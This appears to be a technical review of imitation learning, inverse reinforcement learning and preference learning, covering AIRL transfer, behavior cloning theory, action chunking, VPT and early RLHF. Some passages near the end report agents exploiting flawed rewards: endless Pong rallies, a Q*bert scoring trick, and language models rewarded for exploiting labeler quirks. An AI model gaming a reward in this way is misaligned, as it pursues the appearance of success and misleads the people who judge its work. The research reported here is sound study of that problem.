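Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulated tasks. In one, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The demonstrations went around a wall on the left, but the test maze had a gap only on the right. In the other, a four-legged "ant" demonstrated running forward, but the test ant had two front legs shrunk and disabled, so it had to turn and crawl with its hind legs.

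The researchers used each learned reward to train a new policy in the changed setting. They also tested the policy GAIL had already learned there, without further training. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Changed maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward may depend on actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial version of *Guided Cost Learning*, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
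| GAIL, old policy reused | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one. In the ant task, it led to only about 40% of the score achieved with the true reward, but the ant did move forward, which it failed to do with the alternatives. The agent in the second row had the same chance to practice in the new setting and still failed, so practice alone doesn't explain AIRL's success.

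However, GAIL's policy had no such chance, and Fu and colleagues did not test the obvious alternative of recording a few new demonstrations with the changed ant and copying them. They showed that a reward can carry over, but not that learning one is the most efficient way to cope with a change.

### Re-examinations of AIRL

*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites three papers from 2020 to 2022 in which AIRL's transfer stayed poor even with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient reinforcement-learning algorithm. But one of them, *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which reused the original maze and ant tasks, presents its results as evidence that the learned reward helps.

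Zhang and colleagues blame SAC, which gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. They show that when AIRL learns a reward with SAC, the reward includes a term for how random the policy will be in the next state. That term depends on the old dynamics, so it distorts the reward under new dynamics. Their derivation assumes an expert who earned no such bonus, so the problem seems to come more from a mismatch between the expert and the learner's model of the expert than from SAC itself.

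To fix this, they learn the reward with PPO, an algorithm whose objective lacks the bonus, and then train the new policy with SAC. They tested this on the original two tasks and three new ones, two involving transfer to a more complicated maze and one to an ant with legs twice as long. In all five, the combination came close to a policy trained on the true reward, while rewards learned with SAC did poorly. Rewards saved at six points late in training also transferred consistently well. So AIRL's result holds up, but a seemingly minor choice of algorithm can keep the reward from transferring.

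Zhang and colleagues also question the condition about linked states. With random dynamics, each action only has to lead to the same potential on average, so linked states need not have equal potentials. Their example has three states, two of them dead ends. The middle state leads to itself and to each dead end with probability one third, so all three are linked, yet the learner can't determine the reward.

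*Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proposes a new condition, rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, where P holds the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. The condition rules out behavior that can end in two separate groups of states. The paper's case for this condition is less convincing than the counterexample, because its derivation sets the reward's error to zero while trying to show that the error is harmless. Zhang and colleagues also admit that nobody can check the condition when the dynamics are unknown, though they expect it to hold in most real settings. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also analyzes transfer through the rank of the dynamics.

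*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, learned rewards aren't guaranteed to transfer to new dynamics without a restriction such as AIRL's. AIRL avoids this problem by assuming that most of the rewards that fit the data are impossible, which helps only if the assumption is true.

Other researchers have run similar tests. Qureshi, Boots and Yip (2019) report in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that their rewards did significantly better than those of earlier IRL methods, including in changed environments. The project page for *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* describes a method that infers a reward from a single demonstration. In the changed maze, a policy trained on that reward reached the goal while the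 best imitation policy got stuck at the wall.

*Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (2025) proposes learning a reward from two simulated ants with different pairs of legs disabled, then applying it to an ant with a third pair disabled. The ants' legs move differently, but their torsos move in much the same way, so a reward based on the torso has a better chance of carrying over. Someone designing a reward for a real robot would also need to base it on features of the task that stay similar across situations.

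### Measuring a reward without training a policy

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, rewards learned in the same way gave better or worse results depending on which algorithm trained the new policy, which illustrates why reward quality was hard to measure. The usual test is to train a policy on the learned reward and score it with the true one, but a low score may mean that the reward is wrong or that the training failed. A high score also applies only to the setting tested. Comparing the values of the two rewards directly doesn't work either, because shaping can give equivalent rewards very different values.

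Researchers at UC Berkeley and DeepMind proposed a solution in 2020 called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γM(s′) − M(s) − γM̄

M(s) is the average reward starting from s, with a random action and a random next state, and M̄ is the average of M over random states. Any potential shaping changes r and these averages by amounts that cancel. Suppose the commuter gets 2 points for going from home to the office and nothing for any other step. Shaping adds a potential of 3 at the office, there is no discounting, and every option in a random draw is equally likely.

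| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Office to home | 0 | −3 | 0.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Stay at the office | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the correlation, so EPIC also ignores differences in scale. It does count shaping that a learner has attached to particular actions as a difference, as in the example of the swapped doors. It should, because such a reward fails when the dynamics change.

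A small enough EPIC distance also provably limits how much a policy trained on one reward can lose under the other, even with new dynamics. But EPIC needs the true reward for comparison, so it can test an IRL method on a benchmark where that reward is known, but can't certify a reward learned from a real driver. The distance also depends on which steps the user includes, so a reward that is accurate only near the demonstrations may score well if most of those steps are near them too.

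### Rewards that work only near the demonstrations

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *BC-IRL* that maximum-entropy methods tend to produce this kind of reward. They raise the reward along the expert's paths and lower it along the policy's until the two sets of paths look alike. This separates expert from non-expert behavior, but a learner can do that without working out which states are better off those paths.

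Szot and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a task in which a point must reach a goal at the center of a plane, giving the learner four demonstrations. A useful reward would rise toward the center from every direction, so it could guide a policy from any starting position. The learned maximum-entropy reward was high only near the four demonstrated paths, so it would give little guidance to a new policy that started far from them. AIRL's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that training reaches a perfect solution, and four paths leave most of the plane uncovered.

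Their method, BC-IRL, judges a reward by the policy it produces. Each round of training has three steps.

1. Let the policy practice, and improve it slightly using the current reward.
2. Compare the improved policy's actions with the expert's actions in the demonstrated states, using the squared difference.
3. Work out how a small change in the reward would have changed that improvement, and adjust the reward so that the policy would have moved closer to the expert.

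BC-IRL uses the difference in step 2 only to correct the reward, whereas behavior cloning would use it to correct the policy directly. Because the policy explores during practice, the reward has to guide it back from states the expert never visited. Step 3 requires differentiating through the policy update, which rules out SAC and similar algorithms. The version Szot and colleagues tested uses PPO and a state-only reward.

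They tested BC-IRL on the point task and two continuous robotic control tasks, with new settings that included starts and goals absent from the demonstrations. In the harder settings, it succeeded more than twice as often as the IRL methods they compared it with. They report a similar advantage over policies trained by behavior cloning. The result supports their diagnosis, but the absolute gain could be small if the baselines rarely succeeded, and three tasks are a narrow test.

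### When can transfer be guaranteed?

Recent theory concentrates on new dynamics. The earlier theorems about two experts with different dynamics assume that the learner knows both policies exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends them to policies estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. The guarantee covers any new dynamics if there are at least two sufficiently different experts, but only small changes to the dynamics if there is one. Most datasets come from a single setting, so usually only the weaker guarantee applies, and it does not cover a change as large as closing a bridge.

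Earlier guarantees for recovering a reward's parameters required demonstrations that cover all the states. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) remove that requirement for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Their bound on the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve the bound on the error itself. However, they measure error mainly in the combinations of weights that the demonstrations provide evidence about. For example, if no recorded trip involved a choice about tolls, the weight on tolls could still be badly wrong, and the mistake would affect planning only on a map where tolls matter.

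It therefore helps to choose where the expert gives demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first cycles through the available dynamics to estimate the reward reliably, then picks the dynamics that would reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Its guarantee covers transfer to any dynamics, and the rate at which the error falls doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available. Villin and colleagues report that it needed significantly fewer demonstrations in experiments. The method is easy to apply in a simulator, where a researcher can change the dynamics, but hard to apply to commuters, because a city can't close a series of bridges to learn their preferences.

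When no further data are available, the learner can fall back on the averaging that Lazzati and Metelli favor. A policy's value is linear in the reward, so its average value over all the rewards that fit the demonstrations equals its value under the average of those rewards. A planner therefore needs only the average reward, not a separate plan for each one. Lazzati and Metelli call this average the centroid and derive a formula for it. They can estimate it from recorded demonstrations without further interaction, and can also plan under a new limit, such as a fuel budget.

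Suppose three rewards fit the commuter's trips equally well. A new tunnel route scores 9, 3 and 0 under them, and a ferry scores 5 under all three. The tunnel averages 4 and the ferry 5, so the planner takes the ferry. If the first reward is the true one, she gets 4 points less than she would have from the tunnel.

### From simulated changes to real ones

The experimental evidence that learned rewards transfer to new dynamics comes mostly from simulated mazes and simulated ants with altered bodies. Researchers know the true reward in these tests, so they can check the result. But the tests also rely on an artificial expert that follows a fixed reward and a simulator where a new policy can practice for as long as it needs, and neither is available for a damaged robot in a factory. A convincing real-world test would change the robot or its surroundings, train a new policy on the reward learned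 before the change, and compare the practice time with the effort of recording new demonstrations.

Physical evidence on transfer to new starts and goals is mixed. The PR2 robot experiments in *Guided Cost Learning* produced one reward that worked for new plate positions and another that mostly failed when the cup moved. Transfer is easier with a map, because a planner can calculate a route to any destination without trial and error. Google Maps' learned route reward worked for new destinations, though it was less accurate in other regions.

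That loss shows why a new place or population is the hardest case. None of the guarantees covers drivers elsewhere who care less about tolls. The maze and ant experiments don't test this case either, because the researchers kept the task's true goal fixed. Testing it would require learning a reward from one group of people and comparing its predictions with another group's choices. Ideally, the test would also include a cloned policy given the same small amount of local data.

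## Why did direct imitation scale?

Behavior cloning scaled because it can learn from recordings alone, and because its main weakness, compounding error, turned out easier to limit than early theory suggested. Errors compound when a small mistake takes the policy into a state missing from its training data, where it is likely to make another. Newer theory gives better guarantees when the policy chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as words. For robots, better policy designs have reduced the problem without removing it.

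### The classical case against cloning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that cloning's guaranteed performance gets worse with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the policy chooses a different action from the expert in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Over T steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

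εT²

With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100. No policy can have a total loss above 100 over 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can spoil. If a driving policy has a 1% chance of leaving the lane at each step and never returns, it has a 63% chance of leaving within 100 steps and spends an average of about 37 of those steps outside the lane. If it returned immediately after each mistake, it would average only one step outside.

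*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm for collecting the missing data.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what she would have done in each of those states.
4. Add her answers to the training data, retrain on all of it and go back to step 2.

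The policy therefore learns how the expert would correct its mistakes. After enough rounds, its extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate in states that the policies themselves reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. A driver can easily correct a slight drift, so u might be 1, and the bound in the example falls from 100 to 1. If one mistake sends the car off a bridge, u can be as large as T, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

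DAgger did better than earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who can keep supplying the correct action as the learner acts. In Mario, a planning program supplied these actions. A person controlling a robot arm remotely would have to say how she would have moved it while it was doing something else. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, describe such corrections as slow and unnatural to give. Another option is to disturb the robot during the demonstrations so that the recordings include recoveries, but they point out that the disturbance can ruin a delicate task.

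### A better bound for discrete actions

The classical bound treats the error rate as fixed, although longer demonstrations also supply more training examples. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, discuss a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra that takes advantage of this. It shows that cloning's extra cost can grow in proportion to T, as DAgger's can, under these conditions:

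- Training minimizes the logarithmic loss, which is −log of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's actual choice.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step.
- The expert is deterministic, and the learner's set of possible policies includes the expert's.

The logarithmic losses over the steps of a demonstration sum to −log of the probability of all the expert's choices together, so the learner is fitting whole trajectories. Ignoring constant factors, the chance that the trained policy departs from the expert anywhere in a trajectory is at most C/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and C is the logarithm of the number of policies the learner can choose from. A departure can reduce the total reward by at most T, so the policy's expected reward is at most TC/n below the expert's.

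If C is 10 and there are 1,000 demonstrations, the chance of a departure is about 1%, so the extra cost over 100 steps is at most about 1. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound, because a 1% chance of error over a whole trajectory is about 0.01% per step, which makes εT² about 1 as well.

The guarantee is weaker when the expert varies her choices, because the learner then has to estimate probabilities as well as find the right action. In the worst case, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, as T√(C/n). Keeping the gap to 1 in this example would take 100,000 demonstrations, and that number grows with T². Real experts may also use information that the policy never receives, and then no policy available to the learner matches theirs.

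### Fine-tuning a language model is cloning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on example answers, often written by people. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The dynamics just add the chosen token to the text. Training minimizes

loss = −Σ log π(next token | text so far)

Training a language model on example answers is behavior cloning with the logarithmic loss. Suppose the example answer is "Take the bridge", and the model gives its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the whole answer is 0.1, so the loss is about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by making those words more likely.

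Text suits cloning because a model can reproduce a token exactly and uses the same parameters at every position. Pretraining applies the same loss to a much larger body of ordinary writing, so fine-tuning starts with a model that already writes fluently. The favorable theorem still doesn't fully apply, since people answer the same question in different ways. An early mistake also stays in the text and influences everything after it. Developers usually follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, partly on rewards learned from human comparisons.

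### Why robots are harder to train this way

A steering angle can take any value, so a cloned policy will almost never match the expert's angle exactly. Such a policy counts as wrong at every step under the strict measure of agreement that the 2024 theorem requires, even if its angle is only a hundredth of a degree off.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that small errors of this kind can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the expert is smooth and deterministic and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out quickly. The problem arises because the learner doesn't know the dynamics. In their proof, two systems produce demonstrations that the learner can't reliably tell apart, but the expert's corrections for one would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it wouldn't imitate the expert.

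The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including IRL without interaction with the environment, so inferring a reward doesn't by itself prevent compounding error. Methods that train in a simulator, such as GAIL, are outside its scope.

The proof's limits help explain which robot policies work. It applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current state and add either no random noise or the same noise in every state. Its result need not hold for a policy that commits to several actions at once, or for one whose randomness depends on the state. Ordinary cloning also works if the demonstrations vary enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable, no method that learns only from the demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

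Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a stable system designed to be difficult. A standard cloned policy drifted badly, while newer designs like those roboticists now use drifted less. But doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any learned policy, so the newer designs had not solved the problem.

### Predicting several actions at once

Zhao and colleagues helped introduce action chunking to robotics. In this method, the policy predicts the next k actions instead of one, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy uses a new observation. Their robot took 50 actions a second, so a ten-second task would have 500 steps, and chunks of 50 actions would reduce it to 10 decisions. They also tried a smoother version that makes a new prediction at every step and averages the overlapping chunks.

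"Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware" tested direct imitation on a two-armed robot that cost less than $20,000 to build. After about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 80–90% of attempts at tasks such as slotting a battery into place. Since a millimeter's error can ruin such tasks, the result is strong evidence that imitation can handle precise work without huge datasets. But the team also built a controller that recorded precise human movements, and the quality of that data probably explains some of the success.

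Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) write in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that nearly every large robot-policy project has since used chunking. To test several explanations for its success, they compared it with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step using an observation from several steps earlier. The table shows success rates on simulated robot tasks, with the best delay or chunk length for each.

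| Tasks | One action at a time | Chunks | Delayed | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

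A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, yet it did about as well as chunking on Libero, or better, so making fewer decisions can't be the main reason chunking helps there. Lazzati and colleagues argue that acting on an older observation helps because the policy has had less time to drift by then. They prove that for smooth, deterministic dynamics, an ordinary policy's worst-case error over T steps can grow like 2ᵀ. With chunks or a delay of k steps, it grows no faster than (k + 1)^(T/k), provided the policy predicts the expert's actions accurately that far ahead. For T = 20 and k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121.

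Older observations also help with pauses. When people demonstrated opening a drawer, they paused at the handle before pulling. A policy that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has waited, so it may start pulling too early. A policy that plans from an image taken before the pause can learn when to start.

On Robomimic, a fixed delay helped but didn't match chunking. Lazzati and colleagues suggest that a chunked policy also benefits from learning to predict each action from many earlier moments, much as averaging several models can reduce their errors. They support this with a test in which a chunked policy used a randomly chosen delay at each step and performed nearly as well as chunking on most tasks.

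*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for stable systems, where fairly short action chunks can keep the total error from growing with the length of the task. However, a robot using chunking can't respond to a surprise until it finishes the part of the chunk it has committed to.

### What diffusion policies contribute

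If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy trained to minimize squared error may average the two and drive straight into it. Diffusion policies seemed to solve this. They start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a sequence of actions that suits the current camera image, so different starting numbers can, in principle, lead to different valid actions. *Diffusion Policy* (2023) reports an average improvement of 46.9% over earlier methods on 15 robot tasks, and lists handling several valid actions among the method's advantages.

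Later experiments cast doubt on this explanation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared flow policies, a close relative of diffusion policies, with ordinary regression on 28 benchmarks, using the same network designs for both. Flow policies were more than 5% better on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that required high precision. The choice of network and the use of chunks mattered more.

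They also checked whether flow policies represented several valid actions. At moments when more than one action seemed reasonable, the sampled actions formed a single cluster. Averaging 64 samples reduced success on Tool Hang only from 80% to 76%. A larger drop would be expected if the samples included conflicting actions, just as averaging a left turn with a right turn could cause a crash. The researchers then replaced the human demonstrations with ones from a deterministic policy, which left no variety to capture. Flow still succeeded more often than regression, by 72% to 64%, compared with 78% to 58% with human demonstrations. Human variety may therefore explain part of flow's advantage, but not all of it.

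Pan and colleagues attribute most of the remaining advantage to refining an action in stages, with noise added during training. Their simple two-stage policy performed about as well as a flow policy.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) found a similar failure in diffusion policies. A robot had to rotate a T-shaped block and could push it either clockwise or counterclockwise. Even when every training batch had equal numbers of examples of each direction, each of ten trained policies could end up pushing almost entirely in one direction, and different policies favored different directions. This does no harm while both directions work, but the robot would have no alternative if something blocked its learned direction.

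### Learning from a large collection of recordings

Cloning can use any recording that includes the demonstrator's actions, but most online videos show only the results of those actions. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, addressed this problem in Minecraft by paying people to play while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. They then trained a model on 1,962 hours of this play to identify the player's action at each moment of a video.

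Inferring a player's actions from recorded video is much easier than predicting what the player will do, because the model can look at later frames as well as earlier ones. If the view swings left, the player must have moved the mouse left. The model identified key presses with 90.6% accuracy. Researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy with half a billion parameters to copy the labeled actions. Training took nine days on 720 GPUs.

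VPT's policy learned to chop trees, swim, hunt and make simple items. Reinforcement learning from scratch could barely collect a log, because that takes about 60 attack actions in a row, which random play almost never produces. But players need a crafting table to make most later items, and the policy made an average of only 0.19 in an hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. Further cloning on recordings of the early game let it make stone tools. VPT showed that cloning could turn a huge collection of imperfect recordings into a useful starting point for further training.

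VPT also conditioned its policy on earlier frames, as a language model does with earlier text. This works less well on robots. Lazzati and colleagues write that policies with access to a full history usually perform very poorly, and they suspect this is because small datasets cover too few of the possible histories. The Libero benchmark, for example, provides only 50 demonstrations per task. Sequence models may therefore need much more data to benefit from a long history.

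Robotics now has its own large pretrained models. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift toward single models that map sensor input directly to actions. Prominent examples are vision-language-action models, which combine images and language with robot control. Developers train them on large collections of human demonstrations covering many tasks and can then fine-tune them for particular ones.

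The experiments on policy design included two large pretrained models, π0 and π0.5. Pan and colleagues fine-tuned π0 on all 130 Libero tasks and found that regression did about as well as flow. Lazzati and colleagues found that a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on Libero worked equally well with delayed actions and with chunks. So the findings about smaller policies seem to hold for large pretrained ones too, at least in simulation. Neither experiment measured how much the pretraining helped, which would require comparing each model with an identical one trained only on Libero.

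### What more recordings don't fix

A cloned policy can learn to rely on something that merely accompanies the right action. Suppose the commuter is waiting at a red light. While her car is stopped, it is nearly always still stopped a moment later. A policy given her recent speeds can therefore predict her actions very well by repeating the last one, without learning anything about traffic lights. When the light turns green, it keeps the car stopped. Researchers call this causal confusion, and Zhao and colleagues mention it as a reason to prefer chunks to a long history. More recordings of the same kind won't necessarily correct it, because they contain the same misleading pattern.

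The demonstrator's skill also limits the policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that imitation doesn't generally aim to outperform the expert, and that a flawed expert can pass on bad habits. But a policy that copies a slow planning program may run much faster and handle larger problems than the program could. A policy cloned from human demonstrators may also avoid their occasional slips by learning what they usually do, though it won't avoid a mistake that most of them share.

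Rare states are also a problem, which is partly why Aurora supplements its recordings of expert drivers. Theoretical work by Simchowitz and colleagues suggests that collecting more varied demonstrations should help more than collecting more of the usual ones. Collecting varied demonstrations is practical for a robot that can safely mishandle a cup, but much less so for a truck that would have to come close to crashing.

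### Adding a reward after cloning

Reinforcement learning can improve a cloned policy beyond its demonstrations. After Baker and colleagues added it to VPT, the policy made diamond tools, a task that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions. They were the first to report a program that could do this. Cloning had given the policy enough basic skill to avoid much of the exploration that learning from scratch requires.

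The videos contain no reward, so someone has to supply one for this stage. In Minecraft that is fairly easy, because a program can check which items a player has made. Success is similarly easy to check in robot simulators. Lazzati and colleagues score an attempt as 1 if it reaches a successful state and 0 if it doesn't, and the same score could serve as a reward. On a physical robot, a sensor might detect that a battery is in its slot, but a person may have to judge whether a shirt is neatly folded. A developer can train a model on such judgments to score further attempts. With any of these rewards, the policy can be improved without inferring a reward from the demonstrations.

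## Why did comparisons replace demonstrations as the source of rewards?

Comparisons became the usual source of learned rewards for two main reasons. Fitting a reward to comparisons doesn't require planning, and people can often judge behavior that they can't perform. Demonstrations were still used, though. The language models that made preference learning famous were first trained to imitate human answers, and only then trained on comparisons to improve on them.

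### Fitting a reward to choices

Most preference learning uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of two outcomes, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If A and B have equal rewards, a person prefers A half the time. If A's reward is 1 point higher, that rises to 73%, and if it is 3 points higher, to 95%. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the person's choice.

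Suppose the commuter chooses between the bridge and the ring road, with the same travel times, toll and starting weights as in the maximum-entropy example. Both trips score −3.5, so the model gives each a 50% chance. She picks the bridge, which saves 10 free-flowing minutes but has a toll. The gradient for each weight is the bridge's value on that feature minus the ring road's, multiplied by the probability the model gave the ring road, the option she rejected. The gradient is therefore −5 for free-flowing minutes, 0 for queuing minutes and +0.5 for the toll. Adding one hundredth of it to the weights raises the bridge's predicted chance to 62%.

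Maximum-entropy IRL makes a very similar update, but it subtracts the average features of the current policy, which requires planning again every time the weights change. Preference learning subtracts the features of the rejected trip, which is already recorded, so fitting the reward is ordinary classification. Planning comes afterward, when reinforcement learning trains a policy on the reward.

Using preferences saves the most computation in Bayesian methods, which test many candidate rewards to estimate how plausible each one is. With demonstrations, the program must solve a planning problem for every candidate, whereas with preferences it only has to add up the candidate's rewards along trajectories it already has. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, drew 100,000 sample rewards for Atari video games in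 five minutes on a laptop. If each sample had needed an hour of reinforcement learning, the job would have taken more than 11 years. Part of the speed came from first learning a compact set of features and then varying only their weights.

### Judging without demonstrating

A person can recognize a good backflip by a one-legged robot without knowing how to move its joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks of this kind, where neither cloning nor classic IRL works because nobody can supply the demonstrations. For chatbots, the obstacle to collecting demonstrations is effort more than ability. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) argue that users are better at choosing between two answers than at writing a full one, and that collecting ideal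 answers at scale is prohibitively expensive.

Comparisons also provide information about behavior that no expert shows, where a reward learned from demonstrations is often unreliable. People can compare the learner's own attempts, including bad ones, and a choice between two bad attempts still shows which is worse. Even one clear preference is evidence against a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward predicts that people are equally likely to choose either option in every pair.

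However, comparisons only work when the judge can see the difference. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for using large forces at the joints from their simulated robot tasks, because viewers can't see those forces in a video.

### Robots and games

The method of Christiano and colleagues runs three processes at once:

1. The policy acts, and reinforcement learning improves it on the current reward model.
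2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.

The reward and the policy still develop together, as they do in IRL, but the reward update never has to wait for a plan.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Close to reinforcement learning on the true reward |
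| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, often short of training on the true score |
| Backflips by Hopper | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| HalfCheetah running on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour of feedback |
| Staying level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Worked for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |

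The last three are the most interesting, because it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for them. Training on human judgment also sometimes worked better than training on the official score. In the ordinary version of Enduro, people rewarded any progress toward passing other cars, which made the game easier to learn. In Q*bert, however, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The evidence is weaker than the list of tasks suggests, since each result with human feedback came from a single run and the researchers themselves judged the three new behaviors.

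Comparisons were cheap to collect. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" estimates that 5,000 of them took about five hours and would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing in one Atari run.

Researchers had to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changed. When they collected them only at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies.

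### Learning from ranked failures

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) applied the same model to demonstrations. Its method, T-REX, starts with poor attempts ranked from worst to best. It cuts them into shorter pieces, assumes that a piece of a better attempt is better than a piece of a worse one, and trains a reward network on thousands of such pairs. If the higher-ranked attempts get further along a road, the network can learn to reward distance, and a policy trained on that reward can go further than any of the demonstrations.

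The demonstrations for each Atari game were 12 attempts by partly trained agents. The table compares the best of these attempts with T-REX and with a form of behavior cloning that, like T-REX, isn't given the demonstrator's actions.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
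| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Each T-REX score is the best of three training runs, which somewhat overstates the method's performance, but most of the margins are too large for that to explain. The Q*bert score needs more caution because the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, and the policy had found a repeatable trick for scoring points that appeared in none of the demonstrations. In Hero, by contrast, a poor learned reward led to a policy that scored no points.

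These rankings came from the games' true scores. When the researchers paid people online to rank the attempts, the rankings put pairs in the correct order only 63% to 88% of the time, depending on the game, and T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. T-REX could also learn simulated robot tasks by assuming that a learner's later attempts were better than its earlier ones. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) describes another way to avoid human rankings, by adding noise to a policy and assuming that more noise makes it worse.

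### From video clips to language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this method to text. One early attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), had problems with its labels. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four texts, they agreed only about 60% of the time, and the paper warns that training rewards a model for exploiting quirks in how people label. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that this earlier work produced summaries that the labelers rated highly but the researchers did not.

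Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers closely and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, then used its scores as the reward for further training a model cloned from human summaries. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a cloned model ten times larger. Some of this advantage came from length, since the reward-trained models wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, the preference for their larger reward-trained model was still about 65%.

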